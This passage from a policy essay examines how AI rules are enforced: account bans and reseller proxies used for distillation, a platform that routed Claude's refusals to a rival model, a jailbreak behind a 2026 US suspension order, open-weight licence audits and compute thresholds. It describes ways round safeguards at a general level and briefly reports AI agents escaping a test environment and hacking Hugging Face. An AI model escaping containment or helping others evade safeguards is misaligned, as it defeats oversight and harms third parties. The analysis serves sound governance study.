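Automated classifiers largely avoid the crowding problem because more traffic requires more computing power but usually also brings in more revenue. Human review is harder to expand. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026.

The main weakness of account bans is that the penalty can be small. In a hypothetical case where a new account costs $5 and lasts for 1,000 requests on average, bans add half a cent to the cost of each request. Detecting violations twice as fast raises that to one cent. Even very good detection may therefore not deter someone who can easily replace an account. The same ban could be a serious loss to an honest customer who has built a business on the service.

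There is an organised trade in replacement accounts, partly because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. Resellers there and elsewhere run proxy services that pass customers' requests to Claude through large pools of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

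*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The technique is common and legitimate, but Anthropic forbids others to use Claude for it without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

These campaigns grew larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Moonshot secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, relaying almost 300,000 in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. The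 customers thought the replies came from Moonshot's model.

Anthropic makes these accusations against its competitors and also uses them to argue for export controls on chips. But there is no doubt that accounts are traded. The identity-security company Okta found more than half a dozen services advertising on messaging platforms and underground forums, and considers them a fraction of the market. One of them, Poison Claude, could charge 5–15% of the official price because it used accounts with free promotional credit. A misconfigured page showed that it had 881 users. Customers also take risks, since the reseller can read or sell everything they send, or secretly give them a cheaper model.

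Anthropic has responded partly by trying to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts so that it can act against them all together. This resembles Kleiman's advice to concentrate enforcement, although a large organisation can get around it, as Alibaba did with its second pool. Anthropic has also tried to make violations less rewarding by having Claude give users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training a rival model. This could work even against someone with unlimited accounts, but Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to recover the full reasoning.

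In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that providers can often prevent misuse at the lowest cost, since they can see payment details, proxies and patterns of requests long before a regulator can. He warns that restricting open-weight models instead would give the leading companies less reason to fix their own security. Stout is probably right that providers are best placed to stop distillation, and they have a strong commercial motive to do so, but they have less motive to stop misuse that harms third parties.

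### Purposes that a request does not reveal

A provider can see every request and still not know what it is for. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered a network of more than 20 dating apps on which Claude was playing over 4,700 invented people, who talked with at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The app company's instructions read like an ordinary request for role-play, and no single conversation showed that the company was charging users who thought they were talking to humans.

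Restrictions on scientific research are even harder to enforce. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers in countries where it does not offer Claude used it to study or redesign toxins. The stated aim was mostly to develop medicines, but the same methods could produce poisons. Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to stop novices from making known biological weapons, so it let most of the work through. A stricter classifier would also have obstructed people developing painkillers. Anthropic closed the accounts based on the researchers' location, a rule that was much easier to apply than one based on their intentions.

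Anthropic concludes that the most capable biology models should be available only through programmes that check who the users are. It already runs such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and approved users can get looser safeguards. Anthropic then judges the person or institution rather than each request. This should help honest specialists, but an approved user can still lie about a project, and a researcher without a well-known employer may struggle to qualify.

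### Switching to another model

A user blocked by one provider can try another. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), malicious users may already rely on different models at different stages of an operation. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. The platform automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. One of its users was working on making the chikungunya virus more harmful. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and was using new identities within weeks.

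Safeguards on a model still limit what users can get if the alternative they switch to is worse. A researcher working on bird flu used two of Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on its stronger ones robustly block such work. Anthropic estimates that the help this researcher got was mainly clerical. Similarly, the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because it thought their safeguards were weaker. This benefit will shrink as weaker and less guarded models improve, and a single provider can do little about that.

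### What other users pay

Attempts to fix these weaknesses burden people who have done nothing wrong, most visibly through false positives. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users, and many complained.

Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to obtain. Okta reports that Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would require some new users to show a government-issued ID and take a live selfie. Anthropic can also demand verification when it suspects that an account belongs to a reseller or someone in an unsupported country, and it bans users who fail. Honest users who are asked for verification must hand over sensitive documents or lose access, and some have no suitable ID. Okta recommends passkeys instead, which tie an account to a physical device and are hard to create in bulk. Okta sells this technology, but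 passkeys would burden users less than an ID check and a selfie. However, they would not reveal a user's nationality or stop a determined person from opening an account.

Retaining data reduces users' privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it admits that this has hurt its relationship with customers. Investigators do need such records, since the platform for life scientists used a service that kept no data in order to hide what its users were asking. But thieves can steal stored conversations, and governments can demand them. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other information about users and 28 emergency requests. Those numbers are small for such a large company, though the risk could be much greater for a journalist or dissident than for the average user.

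### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

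Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available. Business customers had to work out which of their systems relied on the suspended models. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for indirect connections too, such as an internal tool that automatically used Anthropic's latest model.

The government said little in public about its reasons. It cited national security, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details. Anthropic understood the cause to be the jailbreak Amazon's researchers had reported. The worry was plausible, because Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the same abilities. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New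 Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, oppose the directive but accept that a failure of those safeguards could give an attacker a real advantage against banks and infrastructure.

If officials did not yet know how much the jailbreak unlocked, a short suspension was a defensible precaution. Limiting the order to foreigners is harder to defend as a precaution, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. Officials may have limited it that way simply because export control law was the quickest power available.

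Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said security staff already used other public models for this every day. It also argued that, because no provider can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, applying this standard to every provider would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

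The prediction about halting releases assumes that officials would treat every narrow jailbreak the same way, which they might not. But they did intervene again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI released it more widely in July. Anthropic's complaint about the process is stronger. It holds even if the jailbreak was more serious than the company believed, because a company cannot easily fix a fault that nobody has described to it in detail.

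On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that their talks had made "significant progress". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had added the new classifier for the Amazon method. It also promised to give officials early access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, tell them about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some users soon complained that the restored model was worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily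 strong. If so, the government probably overstated the emergency in its order and gained more from the negotiations than from the suspension.

### How far the comparison with PGP holds

Fable 5's users never had a copy of the software, so one company could comply with the directive within hours, and the government did not have to find or punish any users. Critics of the directive invoked the encryption program PGP, but PGP's users had their own copies, which was the most important difference in June.

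Compliance was easy only because Anthropic shut out everyone, including the Americans whom the order allowed to use the models. If it had tried to admit only Americans, it would have faced the same resellers and false identities that people already use to get around its regional restrictions. Checking every user's passport would have let it apply the order more precisely, but would have reduced every user's privacy.

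The comparison holds better for foreign availability. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the results in Amazon's report, is made by Moonshot in China, where an order to Anthropic has no effect. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* noted that a Chinese model had matched a top American one on key cybersecurity benchmarks shortly before the controls ended. Many foreign customers kept using American software during the encryption controls, but switching to another AI model may take less effort than replacing a browser or an operating system did.

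The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that businesses could download and run on their own hardware. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe these releases as responses to the directive. The directive may have influenced their timing and advertising, but development of the models must have started earlier. Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. This growth began long before June, so it is better evidence that alternatives existed than of the directive's effects.

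The directive could still encourage other countries to build their own models. Stout cites a study of a 2007 American rule that restricted some exports to China. Imports of the targeted goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. An 18-day suspension is a much weaker incentive than a lasting trade restriction, but a foreign bank choosing an AI supplier may care more about how suddenly the suspension began than how long it lasted. The encryption controls created a similar opportunity for Brokat, the German banking-software company.

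Distillation can spread a hosted model's abilities even if its weights never leave the provider's servers. On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 on an industrial scale to build Kimi K3, an open-weight model Moonshot had released six days earlier. If he was right, anyone could download a model with some of Fable 5's abilities, and another order to Anthropic would not change that.

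## Licences for open-weight models

Moonshot cannot ban anyone who runs a downloaded copy of Kimi K3. Like any developer that publishes a model's weights, it can attach a licence, but the licence has to bind people the developer has no contact with.

### How a licence reaches strangers

Most software licences rely on copyright. Copying a protected work without permission is unlawful, so the owner can let everyone copy it on certain conditions. Anyone who breaks those conditions is then copying unlawfully, even if they never signed a contract. A behavioural-use clause adds a list of forbidden purposes to the conditions. Another clause usually requires anyone who passes the model on to include the terms, so if everyone obeys, every recipient gets the same restrictions.

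Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, find no settled precedent on whether copyright protects model weights, but think weights are less likely to qualify than source code because copyright requires a human author. Without copyright, the developer has to rely mainly on contract law, and a contract binds only people who agree to it. Meta's *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* treats any use or distribution of the model as agreement, but American courts have generally been sceptical of linked terms that users had no reason to notice.

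A usage policy that is separate from the licence is even weaker. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the software for. Alibaba also has a usage policy, but neither the licence nor the models' documentation mentions it. Someone who downloads one of these models can reasonably argue that Alibaba has already permitted the uses its policy forbids.

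### Llama, RAIL, Gemma and Apache

Meta's Llama models and Google's older Gemma models have their own licences. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) are templates that any developer can adopt.

| | Llama 4 licence | RAIL licences | Gemma terms | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Those in Meta's policy | A list that varies by licence | Those in Google's policy | None |
| Duty when passing the model on | Include the licence and a notice | Usually, include the same restrictions | Include the terms | Include the licence and existing notices |
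| Commercial limits | Firms with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Some allow research only | None | None |

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* incorporates the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* by reference, making it part of the licence. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* do the same with the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which lets Google update the list of forbidden uses and bars people from letting others use the model in those ways. Meta's policy also withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union, though they may use products that contain these models.

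*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) studied 308 licences created with an online RAIL generator. The generator included ten restrictions in every licence and offered 15 more. Half of the users customised their licences, and they chose more restrictions for models than for source code.

McDuff and colleagues, who class Llama and Gemma as RAIL, put the share of models with restrictions like these at 12.1% on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The share was higher among the 500 most downloaded models there in January 2026, where Chae and colleagues found use policies in the documentation of 21.2%.

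Several leading developers have loosened their licence terms, so some restrictions have disappeared because the companies dropped them rather than because users broke them. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the new Gemma models would use Apache 2.0, partly because developers already understand it. The Chinese company DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which is as permissive as Apache 2.0. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) lists the small Muse Glimmer model under Apache 2.0. For a much larger model, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms". Stable Diffusion, an image generator, went from a RAIL licence to an open-source one and back again. McDuff and colleagues think developers are unsure about clauses that nobody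 has standardised or tested in court.

Even a careful user may struggle to work out which terms apply. For one hosted model related to Gemma, NVIDIA lists its own trial terms and model licence, Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms and the Gemma use policy.

### What the audits counted

People who copy and build on a model can breach its licence in three ways. They may leave out the licence text or copyright notice, offer a restricted model under terms that drop the restrictions, or use the model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud. A hospital could leave the Llama licence out of its appointments software without ever using the model for a forbidden purpose, while a fraudster could keep every notice in place.

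*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.6 million models and about 365,000 datasets. The researchers took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched for them in Python code on GitHub, a site where programmers publish software. They kept only projects whose code loaded a model, excluding those that just mentioned one in a comment, which left about 136,000 projects using 6,999 models. They then used software to identify the licences in each project and compared them with the model's licence.

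Jewitt and colleagues found a licence conflict in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application. In 85% of the conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, often with use restrictions, and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences led to an application with the same kind of licence. The researchers use the term *licence drift* for the loss or loosening of terms as a model is copied, modified and built into other software.

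The 35.5% depends heavily on how one treats AI-specific licences. The researchers got rates of 3.2% and 1.1% when they applied two other sets of compatibility rules, but those rules were designed for conventional software and probably miss real conflicts. Even so, 35.5% may be too high, because many of these projects probably contain no weights, just a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face. The Llama licence requires anyone who distributes the model or a product containing it to include a copy of the agreement, and it isn't obvious that such a project distributes either. Its users would still get the model from a page that shows the original licence. The researchers' tool could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts by suggesting a different licence for the application, so most were labelling mistakes that the developers could have corrected.

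*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examines how licences change when people adapt one model to make another, using metadata from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 links between a parent model and its offspring, or about 48,000 cases. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences, such as those for Gemma and Llama, to permissive ones or ones that require sharing on the same terms. People most often replaced the Gemma licence with Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Gemma's terms require them to pass it on.

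This is better evidence of removed restrictions, because the offspring contain the parent's weights or depend on them. Some of the changes were lawful, though, since a permissive licence lets people add terms. Others may have been careless. About 30% of the offspring had documentation labelled as automatically generated, and on average it was half as long as the parent's. Laufer and colleagues infer that the pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement, but the data would look much the same if developers had never read the licence.

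*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models, 1,015 datasets and 16,408 applications labelled MIT, Apache or BSD. These licences allow nearly everything but require anyone who passes the work on to include the licence text and copyright notices. Only 3.2% of the models and 2.3% of the datasets had both, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 major organisations, seven had both. Among links to applications from models that had both, only 5.75% preserved the copyright notice.

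The licence text is probably missing because Hugging Face users usually pick a label for the model's page instead of putting the licence in its own file, as is conventional on GitHub. A company that omits the text from its own model isn't infringing its own copyright, but it makes compliance harder for everyone else, because they can't preserve a notice that was never included. The finding shows how poorly licence texts and notices are passed along with models. It isn't evidence about compliance with use restrictions, because these licences don't contain any.

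None of these audits measured forbidden use. McDuff and colleagues explain that this is difficult because software can detect that a project contains a certain model, but is much worse at detecting what people do with it. The 0.4% figure therefore doesn't show how many of those applications were harmless or fraudulent.

### One model, one fine-tune and one application

Suppose a company called Alder releases a model under a Llama-type licence that forbids fraud. Bea, a programmer, fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on customer-service conversations and uploads the result with an Apache 2.0 label. A small firm, Cobalt, builds Bea's version into a chat application, and Dan, a Cobalt customer, uses it to write messages that trick people into paying fake invoices.

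Bea's breach is the easiest to detect. If her upload lists Alder's model as its parent, anyone can compare the two licences, as Laufer and colleagues did for large numbers of models. Alder could sue her for breach of contract, since she accepted the licence when she downloaded the model, and perhaps for copyright infringement. But the model was free, so Alder would struggle to show that the wrong label had cost it money. Most practically, Alder could ask the hosting site to correct the label or remove the upload. If Bea hides where her model came from, Alder first needs technical evidence that her weights derive from its own.

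Cobalt has seen only the Apache label. If copyright protects the weights, Bea could not grant permissions she didn't have, and Cobalt may be infringing without knowing it. Alder could then seek an injunction, a court order to stop, which would seriously threaten a firm whose product depends on the model. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, Alder would have to argue that Cobalt agreed to a licence it had never seen. Alder would also have to find out that Cobalt was using the model, which is hard if Cobalt keeps its code private.

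Dan is the only one who has used the model for something harmful, and Alder is badly placed to stop him. Cobalt could notice the messages if it runs the model on its own servers, and it could close his account. Under terms like Gemma's, Alder could try to hold Cobalt responsible for letting Dan misuse the model, but Dan has probably accepted only Cobalt's terms. His victims generally can't sue under a licence they have no part in, but they don't need to, because fraud is illegal and the police can pursue Dan whatever the licence says. If he runs Bea's model on his own computer, probably nobody will notice until a victim complains.

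A licence adds little against conduct that is already a crime. It matters more for conduct that may otherwise be lawful. Meta's Llama 4 policy, for example, requires licensees to tell users about an AI system's known dangers.

### Real lawsuits

Courts have enforced ordinary open-source licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court treated such a licence's conditions as enforceable under copyright law. In *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024), a French appeals court awarded substantial damages for violations of the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a program to share its source code. Jewitt and colleagues cite both cases in their 2026 audit and also mention legal actions against distributors and retailers over software licence violations.

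These cases concerned attribution and the sharing of source code, not forbidden purposes. The defendants were identifiable, and the owner could find the breach by inspecting the product. According to McDuff and colleagues, the use restrictions in AI licences had not been tested in court by 2025. The court in the first such case would probably have to decide whether anyone owns copyright in weights, and a developer might rather leave that question open than risk losing.

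### Firms, hosting sites and tracking tools

Defenders can point out that these licences still bind large firms. A company with 700 million monthly users could not easily keep its use of Llama secret, and it has lawyers as well as a reputation and revenue to protect, as the American software exporters did in the 1990s. Meta's clause applies to so few companies that Meta could check on them one by one. The audits neither confirm nor contradict this argument, because they examined public code and companies keep most of their code private.

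Chae and colleagues propose that hosting sites such as Hugging Face remove, hide or restrict models with a documented record of misuse, and make people acknowledge safety information before downloading. Removal would make a model harder to find, but people could still share the weights through BitTorrent.

Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers have more control, because they can see requests. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a post on Google's developer forum, an amateur programmer called Dawid_M asked what the rules allowed them to build with Gemma 4. According to the reply, Google's service terms and Prohibited Use Policy applied because Dawid_M was using the model through Google's servers and had not downloaded it. Anyone who uses Google's servers is therefore subject to the restrictions that Google gave up when it chose the Apache 2.0 licence.

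Online hosting services matter more for large models. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Meta suggests running it at home on two high-end Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Most people will find it easier to pay a company that offers it online. But Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, is designed for consumer hardware, and small models keep improving.

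To track compliance better, McDuff and colleagues suggest *fingerprinting*, which would let a developer recognise a descendant of its model, *watermarks* that mark a model's output, and a public channel for reporting violations. Chae and colleagues suggest cryptographically signed documentation that stays with a model as people modify it, and a version of Apache 2.0 with a use policy built in. In the example above, these tools would help Alder catch Bea and perhaps Cobalt. Dan would be harder to catch, since a watermark shows which model wrote a message but not who sent it, and someone who runs their own copy can turn off some kinds of watermark.

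Chae and colleagues also argue that use policies can establish shared expectations even where nobody can enforce them in court. That is plausible for professional developers who care what their peers think. But a norm can hardly spread through documents that most projects leave out, so better paperwork may matter more than it seems.

### Export rules for published weights

Governments can restrict weights directly, but two large attempts at AI export control exempted published weights. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule. It mainly restricted exports of advanced chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to much of the world. It did not apply to published weights, because the department judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks at the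 time. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since controlling them would have achieved little. This exemption was a kind of foreign availability test, which officials had refused to apply to encryption.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

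China's approach matters at least as much, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

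The exemption reflects the fact that a government cannot recall what is already public. If the final rules require even a simplified licence for new open-weight releases, officials could stop a model before anyone outside China has a copy, which is the only time such a control can fully work. It is impossible to tell from a draft how often they would refuse, and the ministry has said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

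### Restricting release itself

The case for restricting release rests on the weakness of licences. Once a model is published, a government has to deal with everyone who holds a copy instead of a single developer. People who want to do serious harm will ignore the licence, and one release is enough to supply all of them, as one export of PGP was. If a model would give real help with a biological attack, damages from Bea or Cobalt would not make up for publishing it.

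Opponents reply that the harm from a release depends on what it adds to the models already available. If an equally good Chinese model is available, stopping an American company from publishing changes little, except that more people will use the Chinese one. Restrictions also burden honest users. Open weights let people run a model at home, where no provider can read their requests and no government can cut them off overnight, as happened to Fable 5's users in June. Researchers can inspect the model and repeat each other's experiments, and Meta argues that open releases help safety research across the field. In the United States, requiring permission to publish might also face the free speech objection that Bernstein raised, although weights look less like speech than source code does, since nobody can read them.

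The disagreement is therefore partly about facts that vary by model. Blocking a model could give defenders months to prepare if it is well ahead of what people can already download, but achieves almost nothing if it is weaker. Meta already makes this kind of distinction. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta wants to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder model proprietary. The company released Muse Spark Open after extra safety training and tests against its own framework for severe risks.

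The public loses less from a voluntary choice like Meta's than from a ban, but the decision stays with a company that gains from releasing popular models. It is also hard for anyone to judge what a release adds, because outsiders may later fine-tune the model to do things its developer never tested. A regulator that blocks a harmless model can allow its release a few months later, but nobody can undo the release of a harmful one. This is a good reason to require independent testing before the release of any model clearly more capable than those already public.

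## Compute thresholds

Nobody can test every AI model thoroughly before its release, so a regulator needs a cheap way to identify the few that warrant it, preferably before training begins. Most laws that try to do this measure the computation used in training. As Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a developer can calculate this figure cheaply and estimate it in advance, and a company that rents out computing power can check it without seeing the model. More computation also tends to produce a more capable model. Because more computation costs more money, a high threshold spares small firms.

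### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California's SB 53, all frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ | Publish a report when releasing a model, report critical safety incidents |
| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | More than 10²⁶, and annual revenue above $500 million | Also publish a safety framework and send the state assessments of catastrophic risk |
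| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training runs, security measures and test results to the government |

California's law also protects some employees who report dangers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says California's law inspired both.

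There has been no federal threshold since January 2025. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, on 30 November criticised a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs. He said it would burden smaller developers and was about one-hundredth the level of leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷.

There seems to be no official count of the developers these laws cover in 2026. California's threshold probably covers few developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, each once or twice a year. The EU's threshold covers more developers. If trends up to early 2025 continue, developers will have released between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶.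 But one company can release many models, so the number of developers will grow more slowly.

### Estimating a training run

The usual estimate of training computation is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of *tokens*, the fragments of words on which the developer trains the model. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

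| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 70-billion-parameter model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Meta's Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion per token | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The smaller model in the first row would cross the EU's threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. Llama would cross California's at about 41 trillion tokens.

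DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. Using the total in the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model well above the EU's threshold. The law firm Cravath (2026) warns that efficient designs could make FLOP thresholds less useful.

A regulator can also estimate training computation from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one NVIDIA A100, a chip from 2020, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. If a training run achieves 40% of that, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in three months takes about 10,000 of these chips, and reaching 10²⁶ takes about 100,000. Newer chips are several times faster, but the run still needs a large building and a lot of electricity.

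The laws count more kinds of compute than Heim and Koessler proposed. Their proposal would count only *pre-training*, the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% more compute, and at most about 14%, in the cases they knew of. The EU Act's preamble also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, California counts any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The broader definitions look wiser now, since developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since 2024.

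### Why crowds are not the problem yet

So few firms exceed the thresholds that one firm's violation does little to shield the next from enforcement. An agency that can investigate only five developers a year could do little about file sharers but might be able to inspect most of the firms that California regulates. These firms are also easy to find. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that frontier data centres are too large and use too much power to hide, so satellites and grid monitoring can track them. Regulators can use the data centres and chips as control points, which they lacked when people posted encryption code.

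Small penalties are a more immediate weakness. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* quotes a rough estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that a 10²⁶-operation training run costs $70–100 million. The maximum fine is around 1% of that, and a company might gain more by skipping a duty that would delay its release. Bad publicity probably deters these firms more than the fine does.

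A developer can also be above the compute threshold, obey the law and still not have to report something important. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Lowering the compute threshold would not have fixed this, because the problem was the law's definition of an incident. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

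In November, California's government recommended mandatory independent testing and a power to order a model shut down in an emergency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also says the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies. If "all" includes small developers, California could go from supervising a few firms to thousands, and its enforcement capacity would matter much more.

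A much lower threshold could have the same effect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training above a specified amount of computation. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. By Clark's figures, a 10²⁴ run would cost about $1 million, which many companies and universities could afford.

### Losing force without a violation

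Better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, a level of ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP will take 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years and 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years.

In the best-known estimate, published in 2024, Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, or falling by a factor of 2.8 a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes 2.2 years. Their range of 5 to 14 months per halving gives 1.4 to 3.9 years. These estimates are based on models released up to 2023, and the rate in 2026 could be quite different.

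The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. A fixed threshold therefore covers more developers over time, but it also misses more models that would once have seemed dangerously capable. It is hard to say which way to move the threshold, because lowering it would catch efficient models but burden more small firms, while raising it would burden fewer small firms but miss more of those models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the same dilemma.

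*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

A developer can also get a better model than its total training compute suggests. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to do this: fine-tuning, reusing another model, expanding a smaller model into a larger one, and using more compute when the model runs.

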